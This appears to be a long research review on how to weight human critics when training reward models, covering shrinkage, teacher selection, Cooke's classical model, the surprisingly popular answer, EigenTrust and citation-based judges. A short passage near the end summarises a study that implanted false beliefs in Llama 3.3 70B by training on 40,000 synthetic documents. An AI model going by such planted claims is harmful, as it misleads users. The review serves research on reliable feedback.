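Giving a critic a separate weight for each subject leaves fewer votes for estimating each weight. If she votes equally often on five subjects, estimating her accuracy on each as precisely as her overall accuracy takes five times as many votes. Rare subjects require even more votes in total. If medicine makes up one comparison in twenty, a critic who doesn't choose questions by subject has to judge about 500 pairs to produce 25 medical votes.

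Each HelpSteer3-Preference rater cast about 25 votes. For a critic who is right 70% of the time, 25 votes give an estimate of her accuracy with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If those votes were split evenly across five subjects, the standard error for each subject would be about 20 points. A mediocre critic who is right 60% of the time has about a 34% chance of getting at least four out of five right, but only about a 3% chance of getting at least 20 out of 25 right. These figures assume that the right answers are known; a system that also had to infer them from the votes would need still more votes.

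The usual remedy for sparse data is to pull each estimate towards an average. Suppose a critic is right 70% of the time overall, and we add ten imaginary votes, seven of them right, to her record in each subject. Five right answers out of five in medicine then give an estimate of (5 + 7)/(5 + 10), or 80%, instead of 100%. Fifty out of fifty give 95%. Her estimate in each subject starts at her overall accuracy and moves towards her record in that subject as evidence accumulates, so the method keeps some of the benefit of an overall weight.

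Raj's *PEBS* uses this technique, known as shrinkage, to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Some raters give high scores to everything, and some spread their scores more widely than others. PEBS fits a correction for each rater and pulls it towards the population's average. On PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, this reduced the error in predicting a rater's other scores by 8.58% compared with using one correction for everyone. PEBS doesn't estimate what raters know, so this result doesn't show how much shrinkage would help with estimating expertise.

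All of this requires a record of who cast each vote. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) note in *Crowd-PrefRL* that several recent methods for learning from many users learn without user identifiers.

### What is one more answer worth?

A developer who can afford only a few expert votes may do better by choosing whom to ask than by reweighting the votes that arrive. The value of information is how much one more answer is expected to improve the final decision, minus the cost of getting that answer.

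Suppose the developer must choose between two medical answers, the right choice is worth $100, and answer A has a 60% chance of being the better one. Choosing A now is worth $60 on average. The pharmacist charges $20 and is right 90% of the time, so the developer would follow his advice whichever answer he picked, and asking him is worth $90 − $60 − $20 = $10. A nurse who is right 75% of the time and charges $2.50 is the better person to ask, because asking her is worth $75 − $60 − $2.50 = $12.50. Asking the poet is worth nothing even if she charges nothing, because a vote from her for B would lower the probability of A only to 55%, and the developer would still choose A.

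An answer has value only if it could change the decision. If the developer were already 95% sure of A, a vote for B from the pharmacist would still leave A at 68%, so asking him alone would be a waste. But if two independent pharmacists both chose B, the probability of A would fall to 19%. A rule that considers only the next answer would assign no value to asking either of them, and can stop too early.

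*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses which teacher to ask by considering only the next answer. At each step, it picks a comparison at random and sends it to the teacher whose reply should most reduce the expected error in its beliefs about the reward. The paper assumes that the system already knows how consistent each teacher is, and leaves out the cost of asking.

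*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) adds planning and a cost for asking questions. The system can either act on what it believes or ask a particular teacher. It keeps a probability for each possible set of scores, simulates sequences of future questions and actions, and takes the step with the best average result. In the main test, the system recommended one of three conferences to a doctoral student without knowing how much the student liked each of three types of paper. It could instead use a turn to ask one of three simulated professors to compare two types. One professor guessed, one was slightly better than guessing, and one was almost always right.

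Over 1,000 steps on each of 20 such problems, the system that chose which professor to ask earned more and learned the student's interests far more accurately than one that chose only when to ask and was assigned a professor at random. The second system typically failed to find the best conference. This is good evidence that choosing critics helps when they differ as much as these did. However, the set of possible scores was small enough for the system to update every probability exactly, which is impossible for the neural networks used as reward models.

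In their second test, which program did better depends on whether we count the score during the trial or finding the best vaccine by the end. The "teachers" were three ways of detecting COVID-19 in a simulated vaccine trial: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a PCR test at $62. A program that gave out treatments at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher during the trial than the planning system, because it spent nothing on tests. But only the planning system found out which vaccine worked best. The cost of testing falls within the trial, while the benefit of knowing the best vaccine comes mostly afterwards. Expert feedback is similar, since a firm pays for a poet's judgement once and the model can use what it learned in every later poem.

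Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate a teacher's consistency from votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ln(P/(1 − P)) equals the teacher's consistency, β, times the gap, so we can compare two critics who judge the same pair repeatedly without knowing the gap. If one chooses A 90% of the time and the other 70%, the formula gives 2.20 and 0.85, which makes the first about 2.6 times as consistent. However, people remember their answers, so asking someone the same question twenty times would not produce twenty independent votes. Votes on one pair also measure a critic's consistency on only one subject.

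### When a less consistent critic is more informative

Barnett and colleagues report that relatively inconsistent teachers are often more informative. An inconsistent teacher reverses herself more often when two options are close, so her answers can reveal how much better one option is than the other, though a consistent teacher is the best source on which one is better.

Suppose poem A is better than poem B by either one point or three. A critic with a very high β picks A every time in both cases, so we can't tell the size of the gap from her votes. A critic with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is one point (about 15 of 20 independent votes) and 95% of the time if it is three (about 19 of 20).

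The mathematics confirms this and shows where it stops being true. The probability P of choosing A changes with the gap at a rate of βP(1 − P), and the variance of a single vote is P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the information in one vote about the size of the gap:

β²P(1 − P)

For a gap of two points, this gives:

| Critic's β | Chance of choosing the better option | Information about the gap |
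|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.0025 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.0011 |

We learn less about the size of the gap from an almost perfect critic than from one who barely beats a coin toss. For any gap, we learn the most from a critic who picks the better option about 92% of the time, which corresponds to a βd of about 2.4.

The size of a gap matters when a choice involves trade-offs. Freedman and colleagues' recommender needed an estimate of how much more relevant one type of paper was than another, because each conference offered a different mixture. One conference was the best choice if papers about applications scored 8, and another was best if they scored 6. But the inconsistent professor in this test had a β of only 0.01. A two-point change in the gap would change how often he picked one type over the other by about half a percentage point, and detecting that would take tens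 of thousands of votes. The gain from choosing which professors to ask in these experiments probably came mostly from avoiding the two who knew little.

The result also depends on why the critic is inconsistent. If she clicks at random a fifth of the time and is otherwise always right, she reverses about 10% of her votes whether the gap is large or small, so counting her reversals can't show how large it is. Hiring inattentive raters like her would therefore not help a developer measure the gap.

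### Sending questions to specialists

A system that learns from critics has to choose what to ask as well as whom to ask. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a system that, after each attempt at a task, picks out the actions it is least sure about and asks a crowd of trainers whether each was right. It asks about an action with a 50% chance of being the best before one with a 95% chance. As the answers arrive, it estimates one reliability per trainer. The system learned faster in most of the tests, which included Pac-Man and controlling the blood glucose of simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Erskine and colleagues call these results preliminary, and a program generated the feedback. The system sends every trainer the same questions, so it cannot match questions to a trainer's expertise.

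Developers already do a simple kind of routing by credentials, as when NVIDIA gave science questions to raters with science degrees. Credentials are available before anyone has voted, which avoids the shortage of data, but they are a rough guide to what a particular person judges well. Some methods from medical labelling instead assess experts by the labels they give. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes one by Welinder and colleagues that sends images to both approved and unknown experts until the label is certain enough or has cost too much. It then approves some of the unknown experts based on the estimated quality of their labels. Another, by Donmez and colleagues, identifies trustworthy experts by how often they agree with the majority, so it would pass over a specialist who was right when most others were wrong.

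PrefMoE, a 2026 method that Hosseini and colleagues discuss, routes simulated movements to several "experts", which are parts of a reward model rather than people. Hosseini and colleagues leave for future work both trust that varies with the situation and the use of learned trust to select human experts.

A system that did both would face a problem that passive weighting avoids, because its early estimates would determine which evidence it collected later. Suppose it stopped sending medical questions to anyone who got three or fewer of their first five right. A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing that test through bad luck, and the system would then collect no further votes that could correct the mistake. To avoid this, it would have to keep sending some questions to critics it did not yet trust, even when each question, taken alone, looked like a waste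 of money.

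## What evidence could show that a minority of critics is right?

Methods that learn only from votes depend on the reliable-majority condition, so a pharmacist who correctly disagrees with most of the pool will tend to lose trust. To discover that he is right, a system needs an outside check, meaning evidence of who is right that does not come from counting votes. There are several candidates, most from fields other than AI, such as risk analysis and survey research.

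### Questions with known answers

A developer can ask critics questions whose answers it already knows. Risk analysts do this with the classical model, a method that Roger Cooke developed for combining experts' estimates when data are scarce, as in nuclear safety. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, the experts answer both the questions of interest and calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows. Experts who do well on the calibration questions get more weight on the others.

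The weight combines two scores, which Hanea and Nane call calibration and information in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Suppose two circus creators forecast what percentage of viewers will share each of 20 acts, and the developer has the real figures. For each act, a creator gives three numbers: one she thinks the true figure has a 5% chance of falling below, one for a 50% chance, and one for a 95% chance. These numbers divide the scale into four ranges. If she judges her uncertainty well, about 1 of the 20 true figures should fall in the lowest range, 9 in each of the middle two, and 1 in the highest.

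*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the calibration score in terms of the expected share of true values in each range, s, and the observed share, p. The model first measures how far the two differ:

I = Σ p ln(p / s)

It then multiplies I by twice the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that an expert who judged her uncertainty perfectly would get a result at least this large by chance. The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores.

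| Creator | True figures in each range | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 3 | 0.1% |

The overconfident creator gave much narrower ranges, but half of the true figures fell outside them, when only a tenth should have. Adding ten more creators like her would reduce the careful creator's share only to about 99%. A single good forecaster can therefore outweigh a large group, which a system needs to allow for when the majority is wrong.

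Scores in the classical model seem to reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers scored significantly better on technical questions for calibration and information. Cooke and Goossens also compared performance weights with equal weights and with following the best expert alone. But they judged the results by the same product of scores used to set the weights, and on the same questions, which favours performance weighting.

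In later tests, researchers set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, though the tests still used the product of the same two scores. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) instead measured the accuracy of single-number predictions and reported improvements of 43% with performance weights and 29% with equal weights. On these figures, the weights help, but most of the improvement comes from how the method combines the experts' forecasts.

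Critics cited in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) object that the model's weights are sensitive to the choice of calibration questions, and that the calibration score does not always reward experts for reporting exactly what they believe. The paper adds another problem, which is that the questions may share a cause. If a news story led people to share far more circus videos than anyone expected, most of the 20 true figures would fall in the creators' upper ranges, and the 20 questions would provide much less evidence than 20 independent questions would. Asking more questions improves the estimates but takes more of the experts' time.

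### What could serve as a test item for a poem?

A developer can know the answers to some questions about a poem in advance. For example, the developer could take 20 correctly formed villanelles, break a refrain in a copy of each, and ask critics which version follows the form. Suppose each peer gets 18 right and each general reader gets 12. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record gives log-odds weights of 1.85 for a peer and 0.37 for a reader. With these weights, it would take eleven readers, voting independently, to outvote two peers who agree.

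Those weights apply to broken refrains. A peer who spots every one may have no special insight into whether a poem is moving. The classical model has the same weakness, since it assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will do well on the others. Test items resemble the real task more closely when the task is a forecast. Berg's circus study already contains such items, because it recorded both creators' predictions and the public's response. A publisher could similarly ask critics to estimate how many readers finished each of several novels for which it has the figures. This would identify critics who predict audiences well, but a developer who wants something other than the audience's approval would need a different test.

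A developer could also show critics a poet's first draft and final version without saying which is which, and count the final version as the right answer. This would grade the critics against the poet's own opinion. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT raters similarly compared candidates' rankings with the researchers' own. Such a test can show that a minority of critics shares the judgement of someone the developer already trusts, but not that this person is right.

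### Do critics agree with themselves?

Without any answer key, a developer can still check whether a critic gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should do so before combining anyone's votes, because people often answer questions about which they have no settled opinion. They propose four checks:

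- a retest, which repeats an item later
- a framing check, which rewords it without changing its meaning
- an order check, which changes the order of presentation
- a cross-item check, which compares a person's answers to different items that involve the same value.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the retest and the framing check to two existing datasets in which people rated items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM's chatbot ratings, the same person's scores for nearly identical material differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 cases. In 44 of those cases, the material was exactly the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classify 25 of the 44 as cases in which the person had no real preference, and 14 as cases in which the person formed an opinion on the spot, based on whatever seemed important at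 the time.

In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful requests are, including pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words. Scores for these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted even among people who passed attention checks. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained little or none of the difference between consistent and inconsistent people, so a developer would have to test for consistency directly.

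A retest sets limits on a critic's accuracy. Suppose a critic compares 50 pairs of poems twice and contradicts herself on nine of them. If each pair has a right answer, she was right once and wrong once on each of those nine pairs. At least nine of her 100 votes were therefore right and at least nine were wrong, so her accuracy is between 9% and 91%. A critic who never contradicts herself could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

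The retest can therefore lower a critic's weight but cannot justify raising it. Even if a critic's errors are independent from one occasion to the next, one who is right 90% of the time agrees with herself on 82% of pairs, and so does one who is wrong 90% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters can be consistent, so a retest would not reveal that they are answering different questions.

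In PluriHarms, removing inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the participants rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Part of this difference may arise because people whose scores are near the top of a scale have less room to vary. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so the higher ratings don't establish that the consistent people noticed dangers the others missed. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent people would produce a better reward model.

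For creative writing, retests would be most useful for showing whether general readers, such as those who judged imitations of famous authors, disagree because of taste or inattention. If they chose the same passages again a month later, their tastes probably differ. If their choices changed at random, a developer could give their votes less weight without deciding whether experts have better judgement. Repeated questions take votes away from new pairs, but a small sample would be enough to compare groups.

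### The surprisingly popular answer

Critics with knowledge that others lack often know that they are in the minority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this to identify cases where the majority is wrong. They ask each person to answer a question and to predict what share of other people will choose each answer. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

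The main example in "A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect most others to get it wrong. Since both groups predict many yes votes, "no" gets more votes than the average prediction. This makes "no" the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct. Weighting votes by confidence didn't help with this question, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

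The same reasoning works for a poem, using the probabilities from Prelec and colleagues' coin-tossing example. Suppose critics have to say whether a poem is a correctly formed villanelle. If it is, 90% will say yes. If it has a fault, only 40% will notice, so 60% will still say yes. The critics know these percentages, and before reading the poem they think it is as likely to have a fault as not.

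A critic who finds no fault now thinks the poem has a 60% chance of being correct, so she predicts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78% yes votes. A critic who finds a fault thinks the chance is 20% and predicts 66% yes votes. If the poem does have a fault, 60% of the critics vote yes and the average prediction is 73%. "Yes" has fewer votes than predicted, so the rule selects "no", although most critics voted yes. If the poem is correct, 90% vote yes, which is more than the average prediction of 77%, so the rule selects "yes", the same answer as the majority.

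Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule always selects the best answer given the available evidence if there are very many respondents and they reason in this ideal way. In tests with real people on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a close vote and the rule had fewer chances to overturn the majority.

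The art test compared 20 professionals, most of them gallery managers, with 20 graduate students who had taken no art courses. Both groups looked at reproductions of 90 twentieth-century artworks, placed each in one of four price ranges and predicted how many people in their group would value it above $30,000. Individually, 14 of the professionals and five of the students could tell more expensive works from cheaper ones to a statistically significant degree.

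Voting made the professionals worse at recognising expensive works. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. This removed the bias, and the rule then distinguished prices about as well as the best individuals in each group.

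The rule works on each question separately, so it needs no record of critics' past votes. A developer who wants lasting trust weights could use its answers instead of the majority's as the first guesses in Dawid and Skene's method. In the example of the faulty villanelle, the 40% who noticed the fault would then gain credit instead of losing it. The published test did not try this, and raters would have to answer a second question about every pair.

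The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. If 10% of readers wrongly believe that a sonnet has twelve lines, and people predict on average that only 5% believe this, the rule selects the wrong answer because it is more popular than predicted. The proof assumes that people know how common each belief would be if it were true or false, which excludes such cases. Critics who have talked to one another about poetry may be able to estimate this, but anonymous raters would probably find it difficult.

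An artwork's market price is also a fact. Participants gave each work a thumbs up or thumbs down too, and predicted how many professionals and students would like it, but Prelec and colleagues do not use those answers in their paper. If more people like a poem than the group predicted, this does not show that the people who dislike it are mistaken, only that the group underestimated how many would like it.

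### Recognition by trusted peers

An artist who can't judge a critic directly may ask whom other good critics respect. This seems circular, because she must already know who the good critics are, but the circle has a mathematical solution. Google's PageRank uses it to rank web pages, giving more importance to pages that receive links from other important pages. EigenTrust, a method from 2003 for file-sharing networks, uses it to decide which users to trust. For critics, the formula is

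t = (1 − a)C′t + ap

Here t is the list of trust weights, which add up to 1. Each row of C shows how one critic divides her recognition among the others. C′ is C with its rows and columns exchanged, so C′t adds up the recognition each critic receives, weighted by the trust weight of the critic who gives it. The starting set p contains the critics the developer trusts from the outset, and a is the share of the weight that always comes directly from that set.

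Suppose Anna and Ben are general readers who recognise only each other, and Clara is a poet who recognises neither. EigenTrust treats a person who trusts nobody as trusting the starting set. With a = 0.2, the weights are:

| Starting set | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Anna only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Clara only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, Anna's weight is 0.8 times Ben's plus 0.2, and Ben's is 0.8 times Anna's, so their weights are 0.56 and 0.44. The critics recognise the same people in all three rows, but Clara ends up with all of the weight or none of it depending on where the developer started. If Anna divided her recognition equally between Ben and Clara, Clara's weight in the second row would rise from 0 to 0.22.

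The starting set has less influence when critics recognise one another widely. It gets 20% of the weight, the people they recognise get 16%, the people whom those people recognise get about 13%, and so on. A critic whom nobody in this chain recognises gets no weight. A developer who started from the French Academy of the 1870s would have given the Impressionists little weight, but a great deal if they had started from Caillebotte instead.

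Recognition can therefore spread trust from a few critics to many, including critics who have never taken a test, but it can't show that the first few deserved it. A developer could choose those first critics using some other check, for instance by giving each critic a share of p based on her score on test items.

### Does recognition follow quality or access?

Critics who recognise one another may be responding to good judgement or to reputation. A large dataset from the art world bears on this question, although it concerns galleries' recognition of artists. In *Quantifying reputation and success in art*, Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the exhibition histories of 496,354 artists between 1980 and 2016, across about 16,000 galleries and 7,600 museums. They linked two institutions whenever an artist exhibited first at one and then at the other. They then scored each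 institution's prestige recursively, much as PageRank does, so that an institution ranks highly if it has strong links to other highly ranked institutions.

The scores matched other measures of prestige well. Institutions that a team of experts had graded A ranked near the top, and the ranking correlated at 0.88 with one based on the prices of the artists' work. The recursion reproduced what the art world already believed about its institutions without using prices or the experts' opinions.

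Fraiberger and colleagues next asked how well an artist's first five exhibitions predicted the rest of her career. They classed an artist's initial reputation as high if those exhibitions were on average at institutions in the top 20%, and as low if they were in the bottom 40%. Ten years later, 39% of the high group and 14% of the low group were still exhibiting. Among artists with at least ten exhibitions, 58.6% of those who started high ended their recorded careers exhibiting at top institutions, and 0.2% ended at bottom institutions. Of those who started low, 10.2%, or 240 artists, rose to top institutions.

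Early exhibitions may be linked to later success because they create opportunities, or because curators are good at spotting talent and talented artists go on to do well. ArtsJournal's *identification please* (2018) objects that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations, however many careers are covered, because the data show early success but not its cause.

Fraiberger and colleagues offer some evidence that access matters. They assume that talent does not depend on where someone was born, so if early recognition followed talent alone, artists from every country would start with similar reputations. They found large differences instead. Artists from many countries tended to start and end their careers at institutions with low prestige, while those from countries better connected to the network had a higher chance of starting and finishing at the top. Artists in richer countries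 may also have had better training, and so produced better early work, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Recognition therefore probably reflects both quality and access, in unknown proportions.

The paper describes a painting in Berlin, *The Man with the Golden Helmet*, that lost much of its artistic and financial value in the 1980s after evidence emerged that Rembrandt had not painted it, although the picture had not changed. If peers know a critic's name and employer when they rate her judgement, their ratings may also depend on who she is.

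Fraiberger and colleagues suggest reducing the influence of access in the art world through blind selection and lotteries that would give some underrepresented artists exhibitions at prestigious venues. A lottery would also provide evidence missing from their own data. The quality of the winners' and losers' work would differ only by chance, so any later gap between their careers would show the effect of access. A developer could use blind selection by having peers assess one another's written critiques with the names removed.

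### What later outcomes can teach

Later research may also show that a critic was right, as when other researchers build on an obscure paper that the critic praised. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citations to train language models on such outcomes. They call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million scientific preprints posted up to the end of 2024. The two papers in a pair belong to the same subfield and appeared at about the same time. The paper with more citations counts as the better one if it leads by at least eight citations and at least 30% of its own total. About 83% of the pairs are from physics.

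A model called Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. During training, it produces eight answers for each pair, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The model then becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored above the average of the eight.

The main test used 1,000 new pairs with larger citation gaps. The two totals in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher total. Tong and colleagues gave the model each pair twice, once in each order, and counted the pair as correct only if the model chose correctly both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. The table gives results for the version of Scientific Judge that started from Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba.

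| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in the news and on social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. Its score differed from the trained model's by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, and the trained model did better in mathematics and physics. The result shows that a fairly small model can match a much stronger one at this task, which is useful because a reward model has to make very many comparisons.

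The test on papers from 2025 is more important, because the model could not have learned their citation counts in this training. It could have seen some of the papers earlier, since Qwen's developers released the base model in July 2025. But on the 194 pairs published from September onwards, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory does not explain the improvement. Some of the improvement could come from greater consistency, since the scoring penalises a model that changes its answer when the order of the papers is swapped. The model also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist, so it was not just recognising famous authors or universities.

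Tong and colleagues then used a smaller Scientific Judge as the reward model for a second system, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up study. Scientific Thinker writes eight proposals for each paper, and the judge compares every pair. Each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five of the other seven gets 0.71.

After training, the larger Scientific Thinker's proposals beat those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose each winner by majority vote. Tong and colleagues asked them which proposal would receive more citations, which is also what the judge had rewarded during training. This panel was right about 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but nobody carried out the proposals, and scientists did not rate them in the main evaluation. When the reward came from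 a judge not trained on citations, the proposals still won 73% of the time, so learning from citations accounted for only part of the improvement.

In this method, selective trust means choosing a community. The citations come from people who write research papers, and each comparison stays within a subfield, so physicists' citations do not determine which of two computer science papers is better. Within the community, every citation counts the same, whether it comes from a leading researcher, a beginner, or a paper that cites the work as a mistake. The model has no information about who cited a paper, so it cannot learn that some researchers recognise important work sooner than others.

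Citations also measure something other than merit. In one of the paper's examples, Scientific Judge predicts that a paper on a training algorithm will receive more citations than one on generating training data, partly because methods for generating data soon go out of date. This is a sensible forecast of how many people will use the paper, but it is little evidence of which paper is better research. A model trained on such forecasts would tend to propose work on popular subjects. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect and biased measure.

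To learn which critics to trust, a developer would have to compare each critic's early opinion with the later result, as in the rule for the hunter's choices. Conference reviewers would be good subjects, because they score papers before anyone can cite them. If one reviewer in three supported a paper that later became influential, her weight would increase even though she had been outvoted. The study does not attempt this. Its test on reviewers' scores excluded the half of each year's papers on which the reviewers disagreed most, and kept only papers with very high or very low average scores. The 88.5% accuracy is therefore no evidence about cases where a minority of reviewers was right.

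Critics' decisions can also affect the outcomes that later seem to confirm them. A paper that most reviewers reject may get fewer citations because fewer people read it, and a poem that no magazine accepts has no audience whose reaction could prove the editors wrong. An editor could reduce this problem by occasionally publishing a poem that only one trusted reader liked.

When the developer measures the outcome also matters. Tong and colleagues collected citation counts for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the newest had been available for about seven months. They note that some papers receive few citations at first and become highly influential much later. A developer who scored critics after so short a time would reduce the weight of those who recognised such papers early, and these critics may be the minority the developer was hoping to find.

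## Can a language model itself learn which sources to believe?

The trust weights that an algorithm fits to critics' votes are not part of the language model, and they give it no way to judge a critic whose weight nobody has estimated. The poet, by contrast, can judge a fourth reader who joins her group by what he says about a poem, whether he gains anything by praising it, and how his earlier advice turned out. A language model could judge a new critic this way only if it had learned which features of a source predict accuracy.

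### Two sources with different records

An early experiment suggests that ordinary training can teach a model something about which sources to believe. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023, published at a conference in 2024). The training data contained questions about famous people, with most of their names replaced by random strings. For example, a question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "queen".

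Other training examples, called definitions, stated who each string stood for. Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random sequence of six characters. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, so "xyz" really was Cleopatra. Definitions with the second tag never did, so a string defined as Socrates had answers that were false of Socrates. Because the tags were random, the model could learn what they indicated only by comparing definitions with answers.

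The second stage tested whether this experience changed how the model learned. The researchers trained it on definitions of new people, some with each tag, but on no questions about them. All the new definitions were true, and nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later examples.

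The researchers describe the effect as "small but significant", and it held across 20 runs with fresh strings and tags. The gap widened when they asked the model directly for the name behind a string. But on that test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag. The model had therefore learned to discount the unreliable source, but on this test it showed no sign of having learned to favour the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this result, which did not recur when they merged the two training stages.

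The tags did not influence the model when they were right only half the time. When they were right about 95% of the time, a false definition from the usually reliable source influenced the model more than a true one from the usually unreliable source. A critic with a good record could therefore mislead such a model on the few occasions when she was wrong.

The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. It also appeared in three other language models, but it depended on details that should not matter to a learner who understood sources, such as whether the person's name came last in the definition.

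### Why might the tags change learning?

One proposed explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a model's parameters. A small training step on a definition changes the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on a related question by about

−η × g(definition) · g(question)

where η is the step size and each g is the gradient of a loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, learning it has almost no effect on the answer.

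Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after the first stage, these gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag, even for people the model had not yet learned about. Larger training batches weakened the effect, as the explanation predicts, but this is only partial support because they also made the model worse at everything else.

Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to retrieve only the reliable kind. With the usual word order, however, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity while it answered questions could not tell which tag had introduced a string. The model is therefore unlikely to retrieve the tag when answering and use it to determine whether to rely on the definition.

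*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a more intuitive explanation, that the model infers how reliable a source is because that reliability explains the pattern in its training data. The tags would then come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a similar explanation but point out that they could not have used it to predict the result.

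### Does the effect extend to realistic training?

Nobody appears to have repeated the two-stage experiment with real publications or real critics. The closest evidence from large-scale training is mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with each document's web address performed as well after 60 billion tokens (word fragments) as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Labels giving a document's quality score or topic had no noticeable effect. Web addresses evidently help a model learn faster, but this does not show that the model is more likely to believe reliable sites.

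A test using false claims was less encouraging. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents for each claim. One claim was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F. The model often applied the claims in related tasks, and it mostly kept to them when a prompt warned that its training had included something false. Claims that contradicted basic science were easier to dislodge. Varying how credible the documents' sources appeared made little difference.

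The two studies are compatible. The model could check the random tags' record against thousands of answers, but an authoritative appearance comes with no such record. Forty thousand documents repeating one claim may also outweigh any effect of the source. A developer who wants a model to learn which sources to trust would probably have to supply results that distinguish good sources from bad ones.

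### Motives

A knowledgeable critic may still give misleading advice if he has something to gain. Paid reviewers have a stake in what they praise, as did the circus creators who overestimated their own acts. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take such motives into account.

Their first experiment used a game in which two players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. The second player sees a harder picture with the same answer, makes a guess, and then learns either what the first player advises or what the first player secretly answered. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved their guesses further towards the secret answer than towards the advice. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed. But reasoning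 in writing first made the models more willing to follow the other player, and they usually moved more than 60% of the way, compared with about 35% for people.

The second experiment varied how much a speaker cared about the listener and how much money the speaker would earn from a recommendation. A model from psychology supplied the standard for a rational response. It assumes that a speaker values each outcome at

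λR(listener) + (1 − λ)R(speaker)

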